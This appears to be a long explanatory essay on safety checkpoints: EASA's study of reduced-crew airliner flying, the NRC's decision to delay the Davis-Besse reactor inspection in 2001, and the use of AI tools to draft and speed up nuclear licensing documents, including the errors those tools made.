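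The saving from eMCO is doubtful. Supporters expected airlines to spend less on salaries and training and to cope better with a shortage of pilots. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, went through an airline's costs by category and found that most would stay the same, while training would cost more. Somebody would also have to pay for the new automation. The economic benefit depends on regulators letting pilots work longer duty periods when they can sleep on board, and Zon and Roelen found no sign of such a change. Without it, a flight too long for two pilots still needs a third.

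### What the second pilot does

In a two-pilot crew, one pilot flies and the other monitors, handles the radio and checks what the first has done. Pilots in the European study described one error this catches, in which a pilot reads a controller's heading back correctly but then sets a different one in the autopilot. Sharing the work also leaves one person free to think when something breaks.

The second pilot can also take over if the first is incapacitated. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite US accident records from 1980 to 1989. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airline flights had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. A modern autopilot could keep an airliner level after its only pilot collapsed,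 but something or someone would still have to land it.

A second pilot who notices a mistake is of little use if they keep quiet. Airlines therefore teach crew resource management, training that grew out of accidents in which a junior crew member saw the danger but did not press the point. It teaches first officers to voice doubts and captains to invite them, and both practise dividing up work and making decisions under stress. In 2014 EASA proposed 24 hours of initial training for pilots who fly in crews and at least 8 hours for those who fly complex aircraft alone.

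Even on two-pilot flights, one pilot sometimes flies without the other's help. EASA's guidance allows one pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes during the cruise while the other flies. The pilot who napped must then wait 20 minutes before taking control. Pilots are also alone when the other goes to the toilet. The eMCO proposal would lengthen these periods to between 120 and 150 minutes and make them routine.

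### The simulator tests

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study for EASA, with the German Aerospace Center among its partners. The researchers compared eMCO with ordinary two-pilot flying in many situations, from a planned handover to a fire or a hijacking. They drew on published research, a survey of pilots, interviews with manufacturers and two simulator experiments.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment, in which nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. One pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone while the captain waited outside. When the flying pilot called for help, the captain returned within minutes but was not supposed to touch the controls or join decisions until 15 minutes after the call. The delay allowed for sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking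 that follow waking.

In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, and the cabin crew called the cockpit four times as the illness developed. Four of the flying pilots summoned the captain after the first or second call. The other five waited until the fourth, when the passenger had a heart attack and a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. One of these five had already decided to divert to Lisbon, missing the fact that strong winds had closed the airport, and noticed the mistake only while explaining the decision to the captain.

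In the second scenario, two hydraulic systems failed over the North Atlantic, the first while the pilot was alone and the second just as the captain sat down. The flying pilots rated their mental workload up to the handover at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the sick-passenger scenario. Two pilots gave the hydraulic failures the maximum rating. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed because an alarm went off.

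In 8 of the 18 runs, the flying pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain to resume duty, and in 4 of those the crew later changed it. The new choice was not always clearly better. After the hydraulic failure, two crews dropped the flying pilot's first choice and headed for London, about an hour farther away, although the cockpit display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. They had left the engines' thrust reversers out of their landing calculation, which made the nearer runways look too short. Niedermeier and Buch could not determine whether this was an oversight or deliberate caution.

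The captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs. Several pilots called a fixed wait artificial, especially for a captain responsible for the flight. If captains will not wait in a simulator, they are unlikely to wait with passengers on board, so an airline could not rely on the rule to keep a half-awake pilot out of an urgent decision.

Production pressure could also delay the call for help. Some of the flying pilots said they would have waited longer on a real flight, and one named operational pressure as the main reason for not waking the captain at once. First officers worried about disturbing a captain for nothing. If airlines planned flights around the rest periods, the flying pilot would have another reason not to ask for help, because interrupting a rest could make the crew run out of legal duty time and have to land short of the destination.

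Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested real sleep in an Airbus A320 simulator with crews who arrived at three in the morning, whereas the captains in Munich had stayed awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar. For three crews, an airport closure cut the rest short after 67 minutes, and an engine fire broke out three minutes later. For two others, the resting pilot had the full rest period, and the fire broke out 40 minutes after it ended. Both groups worked through the emergency steps at about the same speed, but one of the three pilots who had just woken did not feel fit to act, and his colleague dealt with the fire alone.

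That result is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. The researchers had planned for ten crews to fly both versions, but had trouble recruiting and ended up with five crews flying one version each. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. Fatigue in the pilot who stayed awake may also be a problem, since 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

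### The hazards that remained

A system that replaces the second pilot must detect when the remaining pilot can no longer fly. Sudden medical incapacitation is rare. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) puts it at up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours, though Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite the same US research for a rate ten times lower. Partial or subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot is awake but confused, ill or exhausted, seems to be far more common. In a survey with about 6,300 usable responses, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague roughly twice per 1,000 flight hours. Pilots' unions helped distribute the survey, which did not define the term, so the figure is rough and may be too high.

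In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen found no device that could detect the whole range of symptoms as well as a colleague. Eye trackers may not work well with sunglasses and changing light, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes. Software could check for odd inputs, but a pilot may not need to touch anything for long stretches of a cruise. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that is slower than having a colleague in the next seat and impossible on a cargo flight without cabin crew.

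Having one pilot asleep creates other hazards. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask. Healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average, but under eMCO the flying pilot would have to stay strapped in for the whole rest period. An upset stomach would force a handover to someone who had just woken.

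Zon and Roelen concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" could "currently not be demonstrated". This finding is narrower than saying eMCO is dangerous. Manufacturers had promised systems to monitor pilots, support handovers and reduce workload, but had not disclosed how these would work, so the researchers could not judge them.

Single-pilot airliners are further off. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reason that because the only pilot might collapse during take-off, the aircraft must be able to abort the take-off, or complete it, choose an airport and land, by itself. The pilot would then mostly watch, but would occasionally have to make sudden decisions. A second pilot on the ground could help, but assigning one to each flight would not save any salaries. A ground pilot shared between flights would depend on a secure radio link and might be just as bored as the pilot on board.

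### Replies and decisions since the study

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. In a statement reproduced in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, they called their concerns "supported by science" but conceded that this was "not a final verdict". The international pilots' federation IFALPA went further, arguing in a paper for the assembly of the UN's aviation body that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. The European study does not support such a general claim, and the unions also have jobs to protect. Their medical objections are more specific. For example, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue that data from today's long-haul flights cannot predict how well pilots would sleep or stay alert under eMCO.

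Airbus had set out its aims for the aircraft in a 2022 presentation, which Roelen and van Droogenbroeck summarise. The aims included managing pilot incapacitation and drowsiness, helping with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. After the study, AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research.

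AFM linked EASA's pause to union opposition, but the agency had slowed down before the study ended. In January 2025 it moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030, Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. EASA now wants manufacturers to introduce the new cockpit technology on two-pilot flights first, and will consider smaller crews only if experience there proves a safety benefit. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the agency was moving toward specific requirements for AI in aviation, as developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne.

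### Is equivalent safety the right test?

The case for making manufacturers prove safety is that they have most of the information. The proposal stalled when they gave the researchers no details, so they now have a reason to disclose more. If the unions had needed to prove danger, withholding those details would have helped the manufacturers, much as it helped Boeing with MCAS. Without a regulator that demands proof, a company can remove the second person on its own judgement, as Uber did when it took the second operator out of its self-driving test cars.

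But the test can also block a change that would make flying safer. EASA's definition of eMCO requires equivalent safety overall, while the study mostly assessed equivalence one hazard at a time. If longer sleep made pilots sharper at landing, that could outweigh a small added risk in the cruise, but eMCO would still fail a hazard-by-hazard review. Zon and Roelen could not say whether eMCO would leave pilots better rested.

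Requiring equivalent safety also leaves out the size of the saving, which the basic calculation for a checkpoint would include. A large enough saving might justify a tiny extra risk. But eMCO appears to save little under present duty limits, so airlines lose little by waiting.

The harder objection is that safety may be impractical to prove, even if the second pilot has become redundant. To rule out with 95% confidence that eMCO adds more than one fatal accident per 10 million flights, airlines would have to complete about 30 million eMCO flights without a fatal accident, but they cannot fly any until a regulator allows it.

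EASA's plan avoids part of this problem, because a monitoring system can run while both pilots are present and its alerts can be compared with what the second pilot notices. At the survey's rate of two cases of subtle incapacitation per 1,000 hours, 100,000 flight hours would yield about 200 cases. Collecting 100 sudden medical cases would take more than 200 million hours, so regulators would have to accept simulations and engineering analysis for that hazard. If EASA insisted on flight data for every rare hazard, the second pilot would have to stay even if no longer needed.

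A recent decision by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suggests that single-pilot flying has to keep proving safe after the second pilot is gone. Since 1984 the FAA had granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for two, according to aerokurier's *Single Pilot-Verbot für Cessna Citation-Modelle* (2026). In September 2026 it stopped issuing them and said it would withdraw the rest. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reported that a review begun in 2024 had found incomplete records, improper training and falsified pilot checks. Thirteen of the 14 holders of one type of exemption had lost it or failed to get it extended.

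The FAA also found that these jets had about twice the accident rate of lighter Citations when both were flown by one pilot. Since neither group had a second pilot, the comparison cannot show how many accidents a second pilot would have prevented. The broken conditions are a stronger reason for the decision, because the FAA had relied on that training and those checks when it allowed the exemptions. Its review began 40 years after the first exemptions.

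## Davis-Besse: a reactor inspection put off for six weeks

Nuclear plants, much like airlines, rely on a second person to check maintenance and control-room work, and they add other pauses. One official guide to reducing human error is the *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) from the US Department of Energy, which has its own nuclear sites.

Some pauses are part of the written procedure, such as a hold point before workers close the casing of a repaired pump. In independent verification, a second person who did not watch the work checks the result, for example by confirming that a valve is closed. If a mistake would do immediate harm, two people confirm that they have the right valve before either touches it. A second signature adds little if the second person trusts the first. DOE's *Performance-Based Operations Assessment Overview* (2014) therefore has assessors look at whether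 staff carry out independent verification "truly" independently.

Other pauses are habits. An operator who receives a spoken instruction repeats it back and waits for the sender to confirm it before acting, which takes a few seconds. Workers are supposed to stop and ask when they encounter something the procedure does not describe. That can delay a job for hours, and it works only if managers accept that many of these stops will be unnecessary.

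Automatic shutdown needs no human decision. Sensors track the reactor's power, pressure and temperature, and if a reading goes outside its limit, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Plants usually require at least two sensor channels to agree before this happens, whereas a single sensor could set off MCAS on the 737 MAX. The fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so it still needs cooling water.

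Each of these pauses needs a trigger, such as a step in a procedure, a person's doubt or a reading outside its limit. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2001, the danger was under insulation on top of the reactor, where nobody could examine it properly while the plant was running. The plant's owner and its regulator had to decide when to shut the plant down for an inspection.

### A deadline and a compromise

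Davis-Besse's reactor sits in a steel vessel full of hot water under high pressure. The vessel's lid, called the head, was 18 feet across and 6 inches thick. Sixty-nine vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them for control rods. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode carbon steel if it leaks.

The main account of what happened is *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO examined the conduct of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) but not that of the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, because the Justice Department and the NRC's own investigators were still investigating the company.

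In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around several nozzles. A crack along a nozzle's length mostly causes leaks, but one around its circumference can break the nozzle off, and the pressure would then shoot it out of the reactor head and leave a hole. In August the NRC asked the operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. All but two reactors were scheduled to meet the deadline. The NRC gave one, in Michigan, until mid-January because it had already been idle for about a month that autumn. The other was Davis-Besse, which FirstEnergy wanted to run until its refuelling shutdown on 31 March 2002.

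The NRC had no guidance for deciding when to order a shutdown, so its staff used its guidance for licence changes, which lists five safety principles. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of the five, compliance with the existing inspection requirements, and that those requirements were too weak to reveal cracked nozzles. On 21 November the NRC's reactor office sent the commissioners a draft order to shut the plant down.

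A week later FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February. Until then it would lower the operating temperature from 605°F to 598°F to slow the cracking, and name an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. One NRC official considered the measures "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly matter over a few weeks. NRC staff thought the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but learned after accepting the offer that FirstEnergy meant to give the task to someone with other duties.

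The NRC made its decision at a meeting on 28 November led by Brian Sheron, a manager. He asked the staff whether they could accept the February date, and three of them objected. According to GAO's consultants, he then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to operate until that date, and nobody did. The second question shifted the burden of proof, because the staff now needed grounds for believing the plant dangerous instead of grounds for believing it safe. Doubters at NASA faced the same demand before the Challenger launch. The plant stayed open for 47 days past the deadline.

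### What the inspection found

In March 2002, workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid deposits from the reactor vessel head and found three cracked nozzles, roughly as the NRC's staff had predicted. They also found a hole the size of a pineapple, which nobody had predicted, where boric acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel.

Only the vessel's stainless steel lining still held back the water. The lining was about 0.2 inches thick at that spot according to the GAO's consultants, or a quarter of an inch according to Nuclear Engineering International. Its purpose was to resist corrosion, not pressure, and it had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If it had burst, the vessel would have lost its cooling water. If the emergency systems for replacing that water had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

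### The risk estimate

To judge the danger of waiting, the NRC used probabilistic risk assessment, which multiplies the chance of an initial failure by the chance that the safeguards behind it also fail. The staff put the chance that a nozzle would break off at 0.02 a year, or 1 in 50. For the chance that the resulting leak would then damage the core, they took FirstEnergy's figure of 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives the added risk for a full year of operation:

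0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054, or about 1 in 18,500

The delay lasted about 0.13 years, so the added risk for that period was

0.000054 × 0.13 = 0.000007, or about 1 in 143,000

The NRC rounded this down to 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. It had already cut the first input from 0.034 to 0.02. Staff later explained that cut as a switch from a cautious figure to a best estimate. Without the cut and the rounding, the result would have been about 1 in 84,000.

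Three engineering professors reviewed the calculation for GAO. They interviewed about a dozen people with significant roles in the decision, who disagreed about where the 1-in-50 figure had come from. Some credited a national laboratory, others FirstEnergy or a contractor. The NRC had not calculated how uncertain the estimate was, and the professors thought a proper calculation would have shown too much uncertainty for it to be of much use.

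FirstEnergy estimated the chance of a nozzle failure at about one-eighth of the NRC's figure. The company sensibly started from the 16 leaking nozzles found in 15 reactor-years at similar plants, but it left out the four nozzles at the centre of the head, based on an analysis in which they were judged not susceptible to the dangerous kind of crack. Three central nozzles turned out to have cracks through the wall, and one also had a crack around its circumference.

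The most serious fault in the NRC's estimate was that it covered only a nozzle breaking off and left out acid corroding the steel around it. Staff believed that water leaking at 600°F would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals. But evaporation concentrates the acid in the remaining liquid, and tests had shown that this liquid could eat into carbon steel by as much as 4 inches a year. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, had published corrosion data in a 1998 report. An NRC official said the agency had not considered the data because the institute had not formally submitted the report, a step for which the NRC charged a fee.

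Even without corrosion, the estimate exceeded the NRC's own limits. Under the guidance it had borrowed, the agency would generally refuse a change that raised the yearly risk of core damage by 1 in 100,000 or more, and the estimated increase was more than five times that. Other guidance, for relaxing a plant's technical specifications, set a limit of 1 in 2 million for the whole period, and the estimate was ten times that.

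NRC officials replied that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants. They later proposed averaging the added risk over a full year, counting the risk as zero for the months after the shutdown. A short exposure is less dangerous than a long one, but the limit of 1 in 2 million already applied to the whole exposure, so averaging would not have brought the estimate within it.

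It is unclear how much the number mattered. One official told GAO he had ignored it, while others said they had relied on it heavily. The NRC kept no record of its deliberations and took a year to send FirstEnergy a written explanation.

### The dispute over money

On 30 December 2002 Hubert Bell, the NRC's Inspector General, reported that the agency had allowed the delay "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. FirstEnergy had warned the NRC that stopping early could be expensive and cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

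The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied on behalf of all five commissioners in a letter published with the NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003). He accepted part of one finding, that staff should have documented their reasons sooner, and called the other four "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the NRC had from the start allowed a later inspection if the operator could justify it, that the staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern, and that the inspection had proved the staff right about the cracks. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to blame them for corrosion they did not know about.

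The unanimity is less impressive given how Sheron obtained it. The point about hindsight is a fair defence of the individual staff members, but a weaker one of the agency. The NRC had concluded in an internal memo in December 1994 that a leaking nozzle could corrode the vessel head. It set the matter aside because some analyses suggested the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength, but by 2001 nearly seven years had passed.

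Bell's office stood by its report but rejected some readings of it. George Mulley, one of its senior officials, told ENR, a construction industry magazine, that the report did not say the staff had sacrificed public health and safety or given too much weight to money. That is hard to reconcile entirely with the report's phrase "driven in large part", although a regulator can properly consider cost once it is satisfied that a plant is safe. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the charge, but several NRC staff members told GAO's consultants of pressure from industry, Congress and the commissioners to keep plants running. FirstEnergy clearly asked for the delay because of money, but without minutes of the meeting nobody can show how much money influenced the NRC's decision to agree.

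The two sides also disagreed about how much proof the NRC required before closing a plant. Bell found that it had informally come to require absolute proof of a safety problem. Meserve denied this and said the draft order was based on a lack of reasonable assurance of safety. GAO sided with Bell. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. The plant's licence allowed no such leaks, but the NRC thought it could not enforce that rule without direct evidence of a leak, which only an inspection with the reactor shut down could provide.

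Given what the NRC knew and that no accident followed, GAO did "not necessarily question" the decision itself, but it did question how the agency had reached it. The absence of an accident is poor evidence that the decision was sound, because even a reckless seven-week extension would probably have ended without one.

FirstEnergy was more willing to admit fault than its regulator. According to CBS News, a company spokesman said its own investigation had found that plant managers put too much emphasis on production and too little on safety. He said ten managers and executives had left, but maintained that the company had not known before the shutdown that acid could damage the reactor head.

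### How long the hole had been growing

NRC inspectors concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, despite warning signs. In mid-1998 the plant's unexplained water loss rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8. Repairing a faulty valve in 1999 reduced the loss only to between 0.15 and 0.25. The NRC allowed up to 1 gallon a minute, so nobody had to act. FirstEnergy later estimated the leak at the damaged nozzle at 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of that limit.

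Boric acid was also spreading through the building. The air coolers had seldom needed cleaning before 1998, but workers cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and some held rust. FirstEnergy made the cleaning a routine job, much as NASA had come to treat damaged O-rings as normal. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the company later said its staff had recognised all the signs but had seen "no collective significance" in them.

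The best chance to find the corrosion came when the plant shut down to refuel in April 2000. Photographs from that time show rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. Workers left some of it there because the restart schedule limited their time, but the company recorded that they had removed it all. They had to inspect and clean the head through 5-by-7-inch openings because FirstEnergy had put off better access for more than a decade, mainly to save money. A company official said he had shown the photographs to one of the NRC's two inspectors at the plant. The inspector did not recall them but said he would not have thought the rust significant. *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (Bell, 2004) records that the NRC later acknowledged an "institutional failure" in its own work during that shutdown.

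A report that came to light in 2007 concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. FirstEnergy had commissioned it from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, for a dispute with its insurer. The NRC asked FirstEnergy to explain how this finding fitted with the company's earlier analysis, which described a much slower process. The company did not reconcile the two timelines or explain how the years of acid and rust deposits fitted the shorter one.

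The speed of the corrosion affects what an inspection in December 2001 would have found. If the acid removed 4 inches of steel a year, it removed about half an inch in the 47 extra days, and inspectors would have found nearly the same hole at the end of December. The delay then did little harm compared with the missed opportunity in April 2000. If the hole formed within weeks, a December inspection might have found cracked nozzles in a mostly sound head, and the compromise allowed the worst of the damage. FirstEnergy's evidence against its insurer therefore makes the delay it had asked for look worse. The deposits suggest slow corrosion, though they would also fit slow corrosion that sped up near the end.

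Estimates of how close the lining came to bursting vary too. FirstEnergy's contractor calculated that it could withstand more than twice the operating pressure of about 2,185 pounds per square inch. When Oak Ridge National Laboratory cut two similar cavities in a spare vessel head, one burst at 2,700 pounds per square inch and the other at 2,000. In May 2004 the NRC estimated that the head would have lasted 2 to 13 months after the February shutdown. FirstEnergy's preferred date of 31 March was about six weeks after the shutdown, slightly before the earliest failure the NRC estimated.

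### What the shutdown cost and what changed

Davis-Besse stayed closed until March 2004. FirstEnergy replaced the vessel head and the plant's management, and had to convince the NRC that employees would put safety first. In a company survey in November 2003, about 17% of workers still believed that management cared more about cost and schedule than about safety.

The closure cost about $640 million, according to GAO. Of that, $348 million went to replacement electricity and the rest to operations, maintenance and repairs, including $47 million for a new head. FirstEnergy also paid more than $5 million in NRC fines, the largest in the agency's history, and $28 million under a settlement with the Justice Department, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

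Replacement electricity cost $23 million during the plant's routine 42-day refuelling shutdown in 2000, or about $550,000 a day. At that rate, standing idle for the 47 days would have cost about $26 million, and a short inspection followed by a restart would have cost less. Both are far below the $640 million, but that sum doesn't measure the cost of the delay, because FirstEnergy would have faced most of it anyway if the hole was already there at the end of December.

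A fairer test is the basic calculation for a checkpoint, which compares the $26 million with the accident risk that stopping early would have removed. If that risk was 1 in 200,000, as the NRC estimated, stopping early breaks even only if core damage would cost more than $5 trillion. The NRC could therefore have made a good economic case for the delay, although GAO's consultants found that nobody presented one. But the estimate left out the hole in the reactor head, which mattered far more to the case for waiting than any number in the estimate. If the lining had a 1-in-10 chance of bursting in those weeks (an invented figure), and the emergency systems would then have failed 1 time in 370, as before, the risk would have been 1 in 3,700. Stopping early would then break even if core damage cost about $96 billion.

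The NRC at first rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, saying it already had enough guidance. In December 2005 it nevertheless issued a procedure instructing staff to document their analysis and its uncertainties when handling urgent problems that existing rules did not cover. In July 2006 it added safety culture (the priority an organisation gives to safety in practice) to its regular oversight of plants. Extra inspections at Davis-Besse continued until 2009.

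The agency also required closer examination of vessel heads across the industry. This and tighter oversight of how plants correct their own problems added at least 200 hours of inspection per reactor per year. Many plants then installed new heads made with more crack-resistant alloys. The same thing had happened in France in the 1990s, after the country began requiring thorough nozzle inspections at every refuelling and more frequent ones wherever cracks appeared. French plants replaced the heads because that was cheaper than inspecting them repeatedly.

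## Reactor licensing: using AI to shorten a safety review

After Davis-Besse, the NRC spent more hours checking reactors. Since May 2025, presidential orders have required it to license them faster. The checkpoint here is the licence a company needs before it can build or run a reactor. Reactor developers, government laboratories and the NRC now use AI on the paperwork.

### What the review checks and costs

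An applicant must show that it understands the hazards of its plant and can control them. The NRC's reviewers ask what could go wrong, how likely it is, what would follow, and how well the safety equipment has to perform. Guerra and Khlaaf describe this process in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The applicant answers in a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it must withstand and the systems that should stop them. British regulators ask for a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the plant is acceptably safe.

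Dave (2026), in the Argonne National Laboratory slide presentation *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, puts the cost of licensing a small reactor from the US company NuScale at $500 million and the time at seven years. The target is $10 million and 18 months. Recent reviews have taken much less than seven years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Efficiencies* reports that the agency reviewed a newer NuScale design in 22 months, against a planned 24, and the reactor TerraPower is building in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 18 months, against a planned 27.

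Part of the pressure to speed up reviews comes from AI companies, whose data centres need electricity. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI will raise data centres' power demand by 160% by 2030. Microsoft stands to gain from faster licensing because it has agreed to buy nuclear power and also sells AI tools for licence applications. In one presentation, it called licensing "the single biggest bottleneck" for new nuclear projects. Guerra and Khlaaf doubt this, because a nuclear plant often takes 10 to 20 years to develop and an 18-month review is a small part of that.

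### The 18-month deadline

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 May 2025. It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and run a new reactor, and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The NRC may pause these deadlines only if the applicant fails to do its part. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order caps those fees, so the agency cannot bill for the extra hours when a review runs long.

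The NRC can still refuse a licence at the deadline, but the order requires rules that let "a reasonably diligent applicant" succeed in that time. A reviewer who still has a doubt in the seventeenth month may therefore have to choose between missing the deadline and turning down a company that has answered every question so far.

Other parts of the order reduce the number of people who review safety. The NRC must cut staff, although it may add some for new reactors, and must shrink its independent advisory committee on reactor safety to the legal minimum. It must also reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of harm.

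In March 2026 the NRC finished a new licensing framework that lets designers of unconventional reactors show how their plants meet safety goals without following rules written for water-cooled ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) traces the framework to a 2019 law, so the order alone did not produce it. On 1 July the agency proposed a 553-page revision of its older rules. The order had set a November 2026 deadline for finishing such revisions, but the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to consider the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported.

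In October the NRC completed a rule that lets applicants reuse safety data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tested. The agency says it will still review each application independently, but it may not have the staff to do so. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

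### What the AI tools do

DOE's Idaho National Laboratory (INL) announced in July 2025 that it would use a Microsoft tool to generate engineering and safety reports for licence applications (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025). In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on one chapter of a safety analysis. The chapter described a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside a real INL test building.

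The team first uploaded design descriptions, hazard evaluations and failure analyses. The software cut them into short passages that it could search by meaning. The team wrote a prompt for each section of the chapter, describing what that section should contain. One AI agent divided up the task, others searched the passages and wrote the text, and another reviewed it. Nuclear safety analysts then read the finished chapter.

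The analysts found it incomplete but acceptable as a first draft. They estimated that starting from it would take about half as long as writing everything by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues elsewhere call this saving "demonstrated", but it is the analysts' estimate, not the result of a timed comparison. They noted that the people who ran the tool were not nuclear safety specialists.

The errors ranged from obvious to subtle. The draft described boric acid controls and emergency core cooling, which belong to other kinds of reactor. It gave the reactor's heat output as 600 megawatts, though the building was designed for no more than 20. It also included some of the AI agents' conversation with one another. One section gave the building's leak limit as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, while the design document set it at 5,500. A specialist would notice boric acid in a gas-cooled reactor at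 once, but the wrong leak limit would be harder to spot because its units were correct.

Some of this is due to the age of the model, because the government's secure cloud limited INL to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. When the team gave the same section to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both stated the leak limit correctly. Averaged across four measures of quality, Sonnet scored 5 out of 5, GPT-5.2 scored 3.3 and the Microsoft tool scored 2.5. Newer models have since overtaken both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

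In a later, narrower test, the start-up Everstar used its AI tool Gordian to convert a preliminary DOE safety analysis of the same hypothetical reactor into a chapter of an NRC application. Gordian produced 208 pages in a day, compared with the four to six weeks a team usually needs, according to Department of Energy (2026). That comparison leaves out the experts' work on the source documents and on detailed instructions for the tool. One expert checked the result and found it comparable to a first version, or "Revision 0". According to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), Gordian had trouble telling a safety limit from a normal operating range. A reactor can safely leave its operating range but must not cross a safety limit, so confusing the two could hide a hazard or create a needless restriction.

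Companies report larger savings with less detail. Nucleation Capital's *NRC expedites Part 70 license application from Radiant Nuclear* (2026), an investor's page, repeats a claim that the reactor developer Aalo Atomics cut its permitting workload by 92% with Microsoft's tools. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Gates said in October 2026 that TerraPower uses AI to check its plans and designs and to speed up NRC paperwork, but he gave no figures. Other tools only search documents. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon and industry groups offered their member plants an assistant that finds information in operators' large document collections.

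The NRC's reviewers also have an AI tool. In August 2025 the agency launched SimplifAI, a chatbot that uses an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Nakanishi, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, describes versions for staff who review requests to raise a reactor's output. These come with selected documents and ready-made prompts, and the reviewer remains responsible for the judgement. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reports that Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in June 2026 that AI was cutting months off licensing reviews.

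INL helps to lead Prometheus, a larger, three-year project to develop an AI platform for designing, licensing, building and running reactors. It has $60 million in federal funding, and FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported that companies had committed more than $200 million.

### Writing as part of the analysis

Guerra and Khlaaf think these projects misunderstand the purpose of the documents. In their view, the people responsible for a reactor come to understand its risks by producing the safety analysis. An engineer who writes the section on leaks, for example, has to find the leak limit, learn where it came from and ask what could cause the building to exceed it. The answer may lead to a change in the design. If a tool supplies the section in minutes, the engineer can approve it without asking those questions, and so may not understand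 the risks even if every sentence is correct.

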